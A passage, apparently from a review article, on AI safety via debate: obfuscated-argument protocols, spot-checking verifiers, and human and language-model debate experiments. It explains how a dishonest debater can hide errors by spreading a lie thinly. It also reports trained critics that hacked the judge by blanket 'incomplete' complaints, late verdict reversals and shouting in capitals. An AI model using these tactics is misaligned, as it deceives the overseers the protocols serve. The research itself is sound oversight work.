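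The dishonest debater has to spread the error evenly. If the whole excess were in one short interval, only one leaf would be false, but the honest debater could find it by following the large gap between claim and estimate. An even spread keeps each gap small compared with the noise. If the noise shrinks with the square root of an interval's length, as it does when many independent errors add up, each halving reduces the noise by about 30% and the excess by 50%. The lie therefore gets harder to detect as the intervals get closer to being short enough to check.

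If the total is k too high, the excess in the disputed part averages k/2 after one random halving, k/4 after two, and k/2^r after r. This average reaches 1 after log₂(k) halvings. Until then, the disputed part can be expected to contain at least one error. After that, k/2^r is roughly the chance that it contains any error, and each further halving cuts that chance in half. For k = 100, log₂(k) is about 6.6, so the average falls below 1 at the seventh halving. A debate that needs 20 halvings has 13 left, which is why the honest debater's chance falls to about 1 in 10,000.

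A bigger lie helps the honest side very little, because doubling k makes up for only one more halving. With about a million short intervals and 100 errors of one each, the honest side needs about 24,000 runs for a 90% chance of catching an error. 45 runs would be enough only if the total were about 52,000 too high. Random checks can therefore establish that a total is roughly right, but not that it is exact.

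### How well errors can hide

Li and colleagues base their 2026 debate protocol on an exact measure of robustness. In their main example, an AI agent called Alice has carried out a social-science study and defends its claim that a statistical assumption is justified. Everyone agrees to accept the claim if most of the published papers in the field are correct and support it. Each subclaim is that one particular paper is correct and supports the claim, and Alice labels each subclaim true or false.

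Suppose she says that two-thirds of the papers support her. If her conclusion is false, at most half of them do, so at least a sixth of all the papers are wrongly labeled "true". A second AI system, Bob, picks a paper at random from the two-thirds. His chance of picking a mislabeled one is at least (1/6)/(2/3), or 1/4, however many papers there are.

If Alice instead says that 50 of 99 papers support her, a single false label could overturn the result. Bob can be certain only if he checks all 50. The table shows the cases in between, assuming the conclusion is false, Alice tells as few lies as possible, and Bob never checks the same paper twice.

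| Papers said to support the claim, out of 99 | False labels needed | Ratio | Checks for a 90% chance of a catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 50 | 45 |
| 55 | 6 | 9.2 | 17 |
| 60 | 11 | 5.5 | 11 |
| 66 | 17 | 3.9 | 8 |
| 99 | 50 | 2.0 | 4 |

For a majority vote, the ratio in the third column is the fractional block sensitivity. Li and colleagues take this quantity from query complexity, the theory of how much of its input an algorithm has to read. Fractional block sensitivity can be calculated for any rule that combines true and false subclaims into a conclusion.

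A set of subclaims is a sensitive block if reversing all of Alice's labels in it would change her conclusion. Each sensitive block B receives a weight w(B). The fractional block sensitivity, written ρ, is the solution of a linear program, a problem of maximising a sum under linear limits:

- Maximise the total of w(B) over all sensitive blocks.
- Every w(B) must be at least 0.
- For each subclaim, the weights of the blocks that contain it may add up to at most 1.

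Dividing the weights by their total gives probabilities with which a liar could choose a block to lie about. The last condition then means that no single subclaim is false with probability above 1/ρ, even though the conclusion is always false. A larger ρ therefore means the lies are better hidden.

This program has a dual, a second program with the same optimal value, which Bob can use to decide what to check. The dual gives each subclaim i a weight t(i) of at least 0 and minimizes the total weight, while requiring the weights in every sensitive block to add up to at least 1. Bob then picks one subclaim to check, with probability proportional to its weight. If Alice's conclusion is false, the subclaims she labeled falsely form a sensitive block. Their weights add up to at least 1 out of a total of ρ, so Bob picks one of them with probability at least 1/ρ.

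The weights can differ between subclaims. Suppose a claim depends on a dataset being authentic and on most of nine papers supporting it, and Alice labels all ten subclaims true. The claim is false if her label on the dataset is false or if at least five of her labels on the papers are. The best weights are 1 for the dataset and 1/5 for each paper, which add up to 2.8. Bob therefore checks the dataset 36% of the time and each paper 7% of the time, and catches a false conclusion at least 36% of the time. If he chose evenly among the ten, he would catch a false label on the dataset only 10% of the time.

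In a conjunctive argument with q steps, all labelled true, each step is a sensitive block by itself and can have a weight of 1, so ρ = q. If only one step is false, Bob has a 1/q chance of picking it, so sampling has no advantage over checking every step. With alternative proofs, any one of q subclaims is enough to establish the conclusion. If Alice labels them all true and the conclusion is false, all q must be false, so ρ = 1 and any single check exposes her.

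### From one split to a whole debate

The protocol applies this test at every level of the argument tree. Before the debate, everyone agrees on a simple rule for combining subclaims, a depth d, and a limit on ρ. Then:

1. Alice answers the question.
2. She splits her current claim into q subclaims and labels each true or false. If the labels don't yield her answer under the agreed rule, she loses.
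3. Bob calculates the fractional block sensitivity of the split at those labels. If it exceeds the limit, Alice loses.
4. Otherwise, Bob draws one subclaim at random, using the probabilities from the dual program. It becomes the next claim, and Alice has to defend her label for it.
5. After d levels, a human judge rules on the last subclaim. Alice wins if the ruling matches her label.

If Alice's answer is false, at least one of her labels at the first split must be false, and Bob picks such a label with probability at least 1/ρ. If he does, the same holds at each later level. One run therefore catches her with probability at least 1/ρ^d, whatever she does, even if she builds a different tree every time.

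If the question is n bits long, on the order of ρ^d log n runs make the chance of missing a false answer shrink as a power of 1/n. Checking every leaf would take q^d rulings. With q = 99 papers or other pieces of evidence at each split, a limit of ρ = 4 and d = 5 levels, the tree has about 9.5 billion leaves, but each run has at least a 1 in 1,024 chance of catching a false answer. About 2,400 runs are enough for a 90% chance. A conjunctive argument with 1,024 leaves takes the same number of random runs, although it is about nine million times smaller.

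The figure ρ^d combines two cases that Barnes and Christiano treated separately. An argument takes little work to check if its sensitivity is low at each level or if it has few levels. Rearranging the argument doesn't reduce that work. Alice could present 1,024 necessary steps as a single split, which has a sensitivity of 1,024 and fails any reasonable limit. Or she could arrange them as ten levels of two-way splits, each with a sensitivity of only 2. Every split would then pass, but 2^10 is also 1,024, so a run would still have only a 1 in 1,024 chance of catching a single false step.

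Bob only has to understand how Alice's conclusion depends on her labels, not which labels are false, so the guarantee holds even if she is a much stronger model. His calculation may be hard, since q subclaims can have up to 2^q − 1 sensitive blocks, but it is easy if q is small or the rule is as simple as a majority vote. Prover-estimator debate handles the same class of stable arguments, but there Bob's defence depends on knowing roughly what Alice knows.

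Honesty is also a dominant strategy, meaning it is the best choice whatever the other side does. Alice wins every run if the answer is true and she has a suitable tree whose subclaims she can solve, while an honest Bob exposes a false answer over enough runs. These results hold for each question, whereas prover-estimator debate guarantees soundness only on average over many questions, and Bob's strategy there depends on Alice's. Li and colleagues say that dominant strategies are much more stable and tractable to train, but they report no training experiments.

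The theorem idealises real debate in two ways. First, it treats the human ruling on a leaf as correct by definition. If one ruling in a hundred were randomly wrong, an honest Alice would almost certainly lose at least one of 2,400 runs, so a single defeat could no longer decide the debate. Second, the theorem assumes that people can easily verify that the subclaims, once correctly labelled, settle the claim above them. The ambiguity attack makes that step unclear.

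### Why another protocol would not be much cheaper

Li and colleagues also prove that ρ^d is close to the minimum number of human answers needed. The proof assumes that every split in a tree has a sensitivity of at least ρ at the correct labels. Any method that is right with probability at least 1 − ε, for ε below one half, then needs at least (1 − 2ε)ρ^d human answers. With ρ = 4 and d = 5, 90% reliability requires at least 820 answers.

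To see why, suppose a checker asks m questions about a true claim. Every such tree has a set of leaves that would overturn the claim if their answers were reversed, but the checker has at most an m/ρ^d chance of asking about even one of them. Now suppose a second judge disagrees with the first only about those leaves. The claim is false for the second judge, but the checker can't tell the two judges apart unless it asks about one of those leaves. If m is much smaller than ρ^d, the checker will usually give both judges the same verdict and be wrong for one of them.

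The result holds even if the checker can see the whole tree, choose each question in light of earlier answers, question Alice at length, and get help from an honest Bob. It assumes that every leaf asks a different question, since otherwise one answer could settle many leaves. It also counts questions that Bob asks his own model of human judgement. If Bob has time to work through all q^d leaves, doubly-efficient debate needs only one question to an actual person. The bound therefore applies to the total work of checking, and a capable Bob can do most of that work instead of the judge.

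Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove, however, that random choices barely reduce how much the judge must read when the debaters are all-powerful, as in *Debate is efficient with your time*, because an opponent can find the flaw and point straight to it. On a million-bit question whose answer depends on every bit, the minimum the judge must read falls only from 20 bits to 17, even if the judge may be wrong up to a third of the time. They leave open how many bits the judge would have to read if the debaters were bounded.

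The lower bound of Li and colleagues depends on treating human judgement as a black box, meaning that a protocol can use people's answers but not the process that produces them. For ordinary computations, theorists have much stronger protocols that use the computation's inner workings. Li and colleagues think it implausible that those methods will carry over to people, because someone would have to "read the code" of human judgement. Some weaker assumption about how people's answers relate to each other might still help. They also suggest that Bob might be able to exploit the limits of Alice's computing power.

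### What the sensitivity limit excludes

Bob can win without finding anything false, by showing that Alice's argument is too sensitive. This removes the main advantage of an obfuscated argument, since Alice can't hide one error among thousands of necessary steps. But Bob can also defeat sound arguments with the same structure this way. If exactly 50 of the 99 papers support Alice, her claim is true, but she loses at once with an honest count.

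The rule can reward exaggeration. With a limit of 4, the lowest count that passes the sensitivity test is 66. If Alice adds 16 papers to her true 50, she passes, and in a debate with one level Bob catches her in only 24% of runs. If training rewards each run separately, she does better by inflating her evidence than by reporting it accurately. Requiring her to go uncaught in ten runs in a row would remove most of this advantage, since she would manage it only about 6% of the time, but the honest count would still lose.

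Li and colleagues call the limit "a very natural restriction" for claims that rest on fuzzy human judgements. If an argument needs many such judgements and fails when one of them is wrong, people should distrust it anyway. Brown-Cohen and colleagues defend the stability condition of prover-estimator debate in the same way. For example, if people misjudge 5% of the 99 papers, they will make about five mistakes, which can easily reverse a vote of 50 to 49 but can hardly reverse one of 66 to 33.

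Barnes and Christiano's physics debates weaken the defence, because their honest arguments were also long and relatively conjunctive. A judge could check every node of such a tree, but perhaps not reliably enough. If a sound argument has 30 necessary leaves and a layperson wrongly rejects 3% of true ones, the argument fails a full check 60% of the time.

That partly supports Li and colleagues, because a verdict reached this way deserves little trust. But the uncertainty comes from the layperson, and the physics may still be quite certain. A physicist can be sure that a floating object displaces its own weight of water, and can safely build a long argument on it. Such an argument is fragile only when someone who barely follows it has to check it, which is the situation debate is meant for. The restriction makes more sense when the steps depend on opinion or on weighing conflicting evidence.

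How much the limit matters therefore depends on how many important conclusions have arguments with low sensitivity. The new protocol covers the same class of problems as prover-estimator debate, so it doesn't change that number, and Barnes's reservations about the earlier protocol apply here too. Li and colleagues improve the guarantees for stable arguments and show why black-box checking of unstable ones takes a lot of work.

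### Spot-checking without an opponent

If Bob only needs to sample steps, he may not need a second AI system. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) develop this possibility in *How to Avoid Debate*, where a single AI system, the prover, is paired with a much weaker verifier. They are uneasy about debate because it assumes that the two models are equally capable and that one of them is truthful.

Their main condition is that the computation is ε-robust, which means that its output stays the same if at most a fraction ε of the human answers it uses are wrong. In the most efficient version:

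1. The prover runs the whole computation and records every question to a human, together with the answer. It sends the verifier a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that commits it to the entire record.
2. It proves, by an established cryptographic method, that it knows a record matching the fingerprint and that the computation accepts if those answers are correct.
3. The verifier picks 2/ε entries at random. The prover reveals them and shows that they match the fingerprint.
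4. The verifier puts those questions to a human and accepts only if every answer agrees with the record.

If more than a fraction ε of the answers are false, the probability that every check misses them is at most 1/e², or about 14%. For ε = 5%, achieving this bound takes 40 human answers, no matter how many the computation uses. Repeating the procedure reduces the risk further. Like the saved copies in cross-examination, the fingerprint commits the prover to its answers before it learns which ones the verifier will test.

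The cryptography protects only against provers with limited computing power. A slower version also protects against provers with unlimited computing power, but it needs more human answers if later questions depend on earlier replies. In both versions the prover must work through the whole computation, so neither helps with an argument too large to write out. The protocol of Li and colleagues allows a far larger tree, because Alice builds only the branches that Bob picks.

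Robustness in this sense is also stricter than low fractional block sensitivity. Li and colleagues point out that robustness corresponds to giving every answer the same weight. The claim about the dataset and nine papers has a fractional block sensitivity of 2.8, but one wrong answer out of the ten can overturn it, so sampling the answers evenly requires many more checks.

Chen and colleagues open with the example of an AI system that writes a long legal contract, where a person would have to confirm that every passage is correct. This claim is conjunctive, meaning that one bad passage makes it false. Forty random checks could show that probably no more than 5% of the passages are wrong, but a contract with a thousand passages could still contain 50 bad ones. Chen and colleagues cite a 2025 proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that there is no general way to avoid this problem. If the result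 depends on every answer from a black box being right, the verifier has to check them all.

Chen and colleagues suggest that redundancy could make many tasks robust, for example by rephrasing a question or asking several people and taking the majority answer. This protects against honest mistakes, but it doesn't make a conjunctive argument easier to spot-check. Suppose an argument has 100 necessary steps and five people judge each one. A lying prover has to falsify three answers about a single step, which is 0.6% of the 500 answers. With one person per step, it would have to falsify 1% of the answers, so redundancy makes the lie harder to find by checking answers at random. Chen and colleagues leave open how to model redundancy formally.

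They also show how much a known mathematical structure in the answers helps the verifier. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so they almost always differ at a random point. Other low-degree polynomials can also agree with each other at only a few points unless they are identical. If a low-degree polynomial describes all the answers, the prover can encode its questions and claimed answers as polynomials too. Any false answer then changes the encoding almost everywhere, so the verifier needs only one query, even if the computation is not robust at all.

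A database can be extended mathematically so that it has this structure. Human judgement is much less likely to allow this, because the random point usually won't correspond to a question that a person could understand. Chen and colleagues regard the result as a first step towards handling answers that a simple machine-learning model could learn to predict. They have not tested their protocols in practice, and they leave open which realistic oversight tasks are robust enough. Their verifier also needs a description of the computation in advance, so the method does not yet cover tasks that people don't know how to do themselves.

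## Tests with human debaters and with language models

Most of the evidence for the three fixes consists of proofs and worked examples. OpenAI's team tried cross-examination in debates between people, but neither of its 2020 write-ups reports how often judges chose the right answer with or without it. Later experiments with language models measured this, but mostly in simpler kinds of debate that used none of the fixes.

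### Physics puzzles for lay judges

In OpenAI's physics debates, people who understood a problem well debated it, and people who knew little physics judged. The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need a careful grasp of concepts but little calculation. One question is whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts.

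Barnes and colleagues had also tried questions about a text that the debaters could read in full and the judge could see only in short quotations. They settled on physics because its concepts confuse judges. A good question had to be too hard for attentive judges but not for the debaters, and it could not be one that a simple argument would settle. Debaters also had to understand why their answer was right. A question about slinkies failed this requirement because, although videos show what a slinky does, neither the debaters nor the experimenters could easily find a compelling explanation. The team noticed that several other questions were underspecified while writing dishonest arguments for them, when the supposedly wrong answer began to look reasonable.

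The team originally planned a conventional experiment. Debaters would exchange statements of up to 350 characters, and many workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, would read the transcripts and pick an answer. The team would compare the workers' accuracy with that of judges who had read nothing and, as a harder baseline to beat, judges who had read a single explanation of either the correct or an incorrect answer.

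The team dropped this plan partly because the workers rushed. But even very smart, motivated judges who could interact with the debaters and spent about an hour on a question did not reliably get it right. So the team stopped looking for small improvements and set a target of judges finding the correct answer more than 90% of the time in at most ten minutes. The team also wanted everyone involved to feel that the dishonest side was at a fundamental disadvantage.

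From then on the team worked mainly by internal trial and error. It ran debates, looked at how the honest side lost, changed the rules and tried again. The team planned to try to break a set of rules with harder questions, outside testers and perhaps a bounty once those rules worked reliably.

A high accuracy target makes failure easy to detect with a few debates. If judges using a protocol are right 90% of the time, they will get four or more debates wrong in only about one of every 80 sets of ten. But ten debates are too few to show whether a new rule raised accuracy from 60% to 70%. A standard statistical test would need about 350 debates under each set of rules to have an 80% chance of detecting that increase.

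Barnes and Christiano report that some workers from Positly, another recruitment platform, were also inattentive or reasoned poorly. They introduced a short screening test in which judges had to answer all five critical-reasoning questions correctly and get at least one easy physics question wrong, so that the debate puzzles would still be hard for them. The team also added a "question-definer", someone with the same level of physics knowledge as a judge, who explained what a puzzle's wording meant without seeing the debate. This kept debaters from spending their time on definitions.

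### What the team observed

Barnes told Filan that "experiments" was a slightly strong word for this work. People pretended to be the models and played to win, and the team watched what happened.

The team mostly learned how honest debaters lose. In one free-text debate about the iceberg, the honest debater asked whether the water level would stay the same if the density of the ice varied from place to place. The opponent avoided answering by asking what "the density varying" meant and adding another question. Dishonest debaters also gained from choosing how to break a problem down. They could make a series of true claims inside a misleading framework, while the honest debater spent the debate attacking that framework instead of building a case. In response, the team made both sides present their arguments at the same time and then attack each other's.

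Cross-examination came out of the same process, after honest debaters had trouble explaining to judges that the meaning of "displacement" had changed. Barnes and colleagues report that the new rule "seems to help in practice". Barnes told Filan in 2021 that she was most pleased with this rule, and she listed ambiguity among the problems the team thought it had fixed.

These are the impressions of people who designed the rules and took part in the debates. They had changed several other rules as well, and they published no comparison that isolates the effect of this one. They also could not test the rule with saved copies of a trained model, so they used human substitutes. Those tests give some reason to think that early commitment helps against ambiguity, but they do not show how a saved copy of a trained model would answer.

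### The Bernoulli debate

The obfuscation problem appeared in the debate about water squirting from two pipes. Barnes played both sides and could not find the mistake in the argument from Bernoulli's principle. She believed that a correct argument for a difference between the jets had to involve friction or some other loss of energy, but the principle applies to flow in which no energy is lost. She could therefore be fairly sure the argument was wrong before examining any of its steps.

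She rejected the conclusion because conservation of energy rules out unequal jets, but that didn't help her find which statement about pressure was false.

One person's failure on one question shows that an honest debater can end up in this position in an ordinary physics argument, without any cryptography. It is not enough to tell how often this happens or whether a second physicist would have found the mistake.

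### Three trees with hidden flaws

By December 2020 the team was building such arguments on purpose. Barnes and Christiano published dishonest argument trees for three puzzles, about the iceberg, a circular train track and a ball on a string. Every node is a question with an honest and a dishonest answer. Together, the dishonest answers to the questions under a node should imply the dishonest answer to that node's question. In one tree, for example, two "yes" answers should establish that something speeds up.

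A node in a tree of this kind can be flawed either because the answers below it don't imply its own answer, or because a dishonest answer there is obviously worse than the honest one. Barnes and Christiano saw no easy way to find the flaw without checking every node. At all the early splits, it was unclear which half contained the flaw.

Barnes and Christiano compared these with the two partly expanded honest trees, which already had about 30 nodes each. They concluded from looking at the trees that length and structure do not reveal whether a tree is dishonest. They report no trial in which judges had to tell honest trees from dishonest ones.

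The team also did not systematically test whether other experts could find the flaws. Barnes wrote in the comments that she would be excited to see someone do it, but that people might not be naturally good at a strategy that machine learning models could use. Failure by physicists to find the flaws in these three trees would be more informative than success, because success would not prove that they could find the flaws in a model's trees. An experimenter could tell 20 physicists that a tree's conclusion is false and ask which half contains the mistake. If they were all guessing, 15 or more would be right only about 2% of the time, so even a small study could reveal whether experts have a useful sense of where to look.

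The topic of the debate also matters. Barnes told Filan that in mechanics she might find a dishonest argument fishy, because arguments from energy are generally simpler than arguments from forces, but that in quantum physics she would have no idea what a reasonable argument looks like.

Barnes and Christiano also found examples of the tactic in free-text debates. It was harder to tell how much it helped the dishonest side there, because a debater who can write anything has many other ways to create confusion.

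### Debates between language models in 2023 and 2024

Work with language models began instead by testing whether judges answer more accurately after reading a debate. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) describes promising results from debates between people, run by Michael and colleagues in 2023, and from debates with existing frontier models, run by Khan and colleagues and Kenton and colleagues in 2024. An earlier attempt to train models for debate had not significantly improved judges' accuracy.

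Khan and colleagues used multiple-choice questions about a long passage that the debaters could read and the judge could not. Each debater had to defend an assigned answer. This design has no counterpart to any of the three fixes. Obfuscated arguments are also unlikely to appear in it, because an honest debater can check a doubtful claim against the passage.

*Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* (2023) addresses obfuscation in its plans. The proposed debate has no argument tree, and the judge reads all of it. If neither side makes a complete and convincing case, the debate can end undecided, so an obfuscated argument need not win by default. This gives up some true answers for safety, much as a judge would by accepting every objection that an argument has a flaw somewhere, even when the objector can't locate it.

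The experiments with models based on Claude 2 did not test cross-examination or the other fixes, because the debaters never saw each other's arguments and so could not question or object to a particular step. Each debater wrote one argument about a passage hidden from the judge, and the judge chose between two answers. Training the judge alongside the debaters raised its accuracy on 500 new questions from 73.1% to 77.7%.

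### Critics that learn to hack the judge

Several experiments from 2026 use a proposer, which offers a solution, and a critic, which assesses it. *Research update: RL on Debate Games shows Proposal Accuracy uplift alongside Judge Hacking* (July 2026) reports on training debaters with competition mathematics. Both debaters started as the same 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, and a weaker 8-billion-parameter Llama model judged whether the solution was correct. The proposer earned reward when the judge accepted the solution, and the critic earned reward when the judge rejected it.

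The researchers compared this with two runs that had no critic. In one, the proposer was rewarded for correct answers, which should set the ceiling. In the other, it was rewarded only for convincing the judge, which should set the floor. With the weaker judge, both versions of debate fell between the two, and the proposer's accuracy on new problems rose during training.

The judge's verdicts, however, got worse. In the version where the critic spoke twice, they worsened sharply after the first 50 training steps, mainly because the judge rejected more and more correct solutions. The critic had learned to harshly criticize every solution as incomplete or insufficient as a proof. It had also learned to call a solution correct in its first turn and incorrect in its last, when the proposer could no longer reply. The verdicts of a judge as strong as the debaters also got worse, but more slowly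 and less severely.

The protocol has no saved copies, argument tree or random checks, but its failure is a warning for two of the fixes. A complaint that a proof is incomplete, with no location given, works much like an unlocated-flaw objection. The judge accepted such complaints against sound solutions, and debate loses completeness when that happens. Cross-examination depends on a judge who holds contradictions against the debater. The critic that changed its verdict had openly contradicted itself. If the judge's prompt included both of the critic's turns, the judge could see the contradiction and often sided with the critic anyway.

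*RL on Debate Games* presents these results as an illustration. They come from one random seed and one dataset, and the researchers put more work into the debate prompts than into the judge-only baseline's. The researchers suggest penalising the critic when the proposer can identify a critique as spurious, or making both sides give their final statements at the same time. They don't know whether these changes would make the protocol robust or only expose subtler failures.

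Brown-Cohen and Kenton at Google DeepMind report similarly mixed results in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They also trained on mathematics with a language model as judge. Without a critic, the judge's rewards kept rising while true accuracy peaked early and then fell. With a critic, accuracy reached a higher peak and levelled off. Debate closed about 45% of the gap in peak accuracy between training on the judge's verdicts and training on the correct answers. For instance, if those two methods peaked at 60% and 80%, debate would reach 69%.

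Brown-Cohen and Kenton's critic pointed out real mistakes, but it also used bold type and capital letters and demanded that the judge reject the solution. In preliminary runs without a limit on the critic's visible text, accuracy fell sharply. Brown-Cohen and Kenton worry that their limit may also keep out substantive criticism. That could be a serious problem when a long argument has a subtle flaw.

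They don't mind if the critic lies, since only the proposer's first answer matters after training. OpenAI used a different standard in 2019, when judges had to identify the correct answer almost every time. In the July 2026 experiment, the proposer got better at mathematics while the judge's verdicts got worse, so higher proposer accuracy is not evidence that honest debaters win.

### Whether longer debates help

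All the early fixes concern what happens after the first exchange, so it matters whether later rounds contribute anything. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal tested this in *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), without training the models and with a critic that could agree with the proposer. In five of eight combinations of models and tasks, the judge was 2.5 to 10.9 percentage points more accurate with debate than with a proposer explaining its own solution. Debate made no reliable difference in the other three, which used weaker models.

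Rebuttals added little. On logic puzzles, judges in one pairing of Gemini models scored 0.906 with full debates and 0.896 with only the opening statements, where 1 is perfect. Judges also seemed to defer to the critic. In one Qwen pairing, the judge correctly identified 88% of relevant cases (its recall) when the critic was right and 47% when the critic was wrong. Harder questions may explain part of that drop. A reader who had worked on earlier debate studies said the setup sounded more like a grader with extra scaffolding than like adversarial debate, which the reader thought oversight research should test.

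*Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* gives a reason to keep the later rounds. Instead of training the debaters, it generated several responses and kept the one that did best with the judge, which imitates some of the pressure of training. Where this led to judge hacking, additional rounds reduced it. Elasky and colleagues applied no such pressure, so the two results are compatible. Rebuttals may be useful only when responses are optimised against the judge. The best-of-N experiment also found no clear benefit from optimising the critic along with the proposer over leaving the critic fixed.

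None of these experiments directly tested cross-examination, the unlocated-flaw objection or random checks, and their tasks are poorly suited to doing so. A capable critic can often refute a faulty program with a single test case, and Elasky and colleagues saw judges receive this kind of help. Testing the fixes requires false arguments that the critic knows to be false but can't refute with a single test case.

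### What would count as a convincing experiment

Barnes and Irving discussed this in June 2025, in the comments on the post about prover-estimator debate. Irving wanted more studies with people. He also wanted datasets designed to probe obfuscated arguments, because researchers put too little work into the details of the problem when their experiments cannot detect it.

Barnes wanted well-trained, well-informed judges who engage deeply with each debate, and she thought the test should be whether they get the correct answer very reliably. An experiment that only has to beat a baseline by a statistically significant margin needs many debates, so each one has to be cheap and shallow. Irving agreed, and had recently told Pfau that this high standard distinguished Barnes's experiments from some later ones.

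The same result can meet one of the two standards and fail the other. Anthropic's trained judge improved by 4.6 percentage points and clearly beat judges who saw no arguments, but it was still wrong on more than one question in five. That protocol fails the 2019 standard because a debater in training has many successful lies to learn from. OpenAI's team insisted on near-perfect judging but never reported reaching it, and gave no figures from which anyone could work out how much cross-examination had helped.

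Guan and Hou tried to train prover-estimator debate and failed, and they would postpone testing for obfuscation until training is stable. They had kept their debates shallow to save computing time, which excluded the deep trees where obfuscation arises. They plan to make the judge's rulings on simple claims dependable first, then get coherent subclaims and a well-calibrated estimator, and then train both sides together. If that training is stable, they would introduce deep trees with hidden flaws and measure how often the debate exposes the errors.
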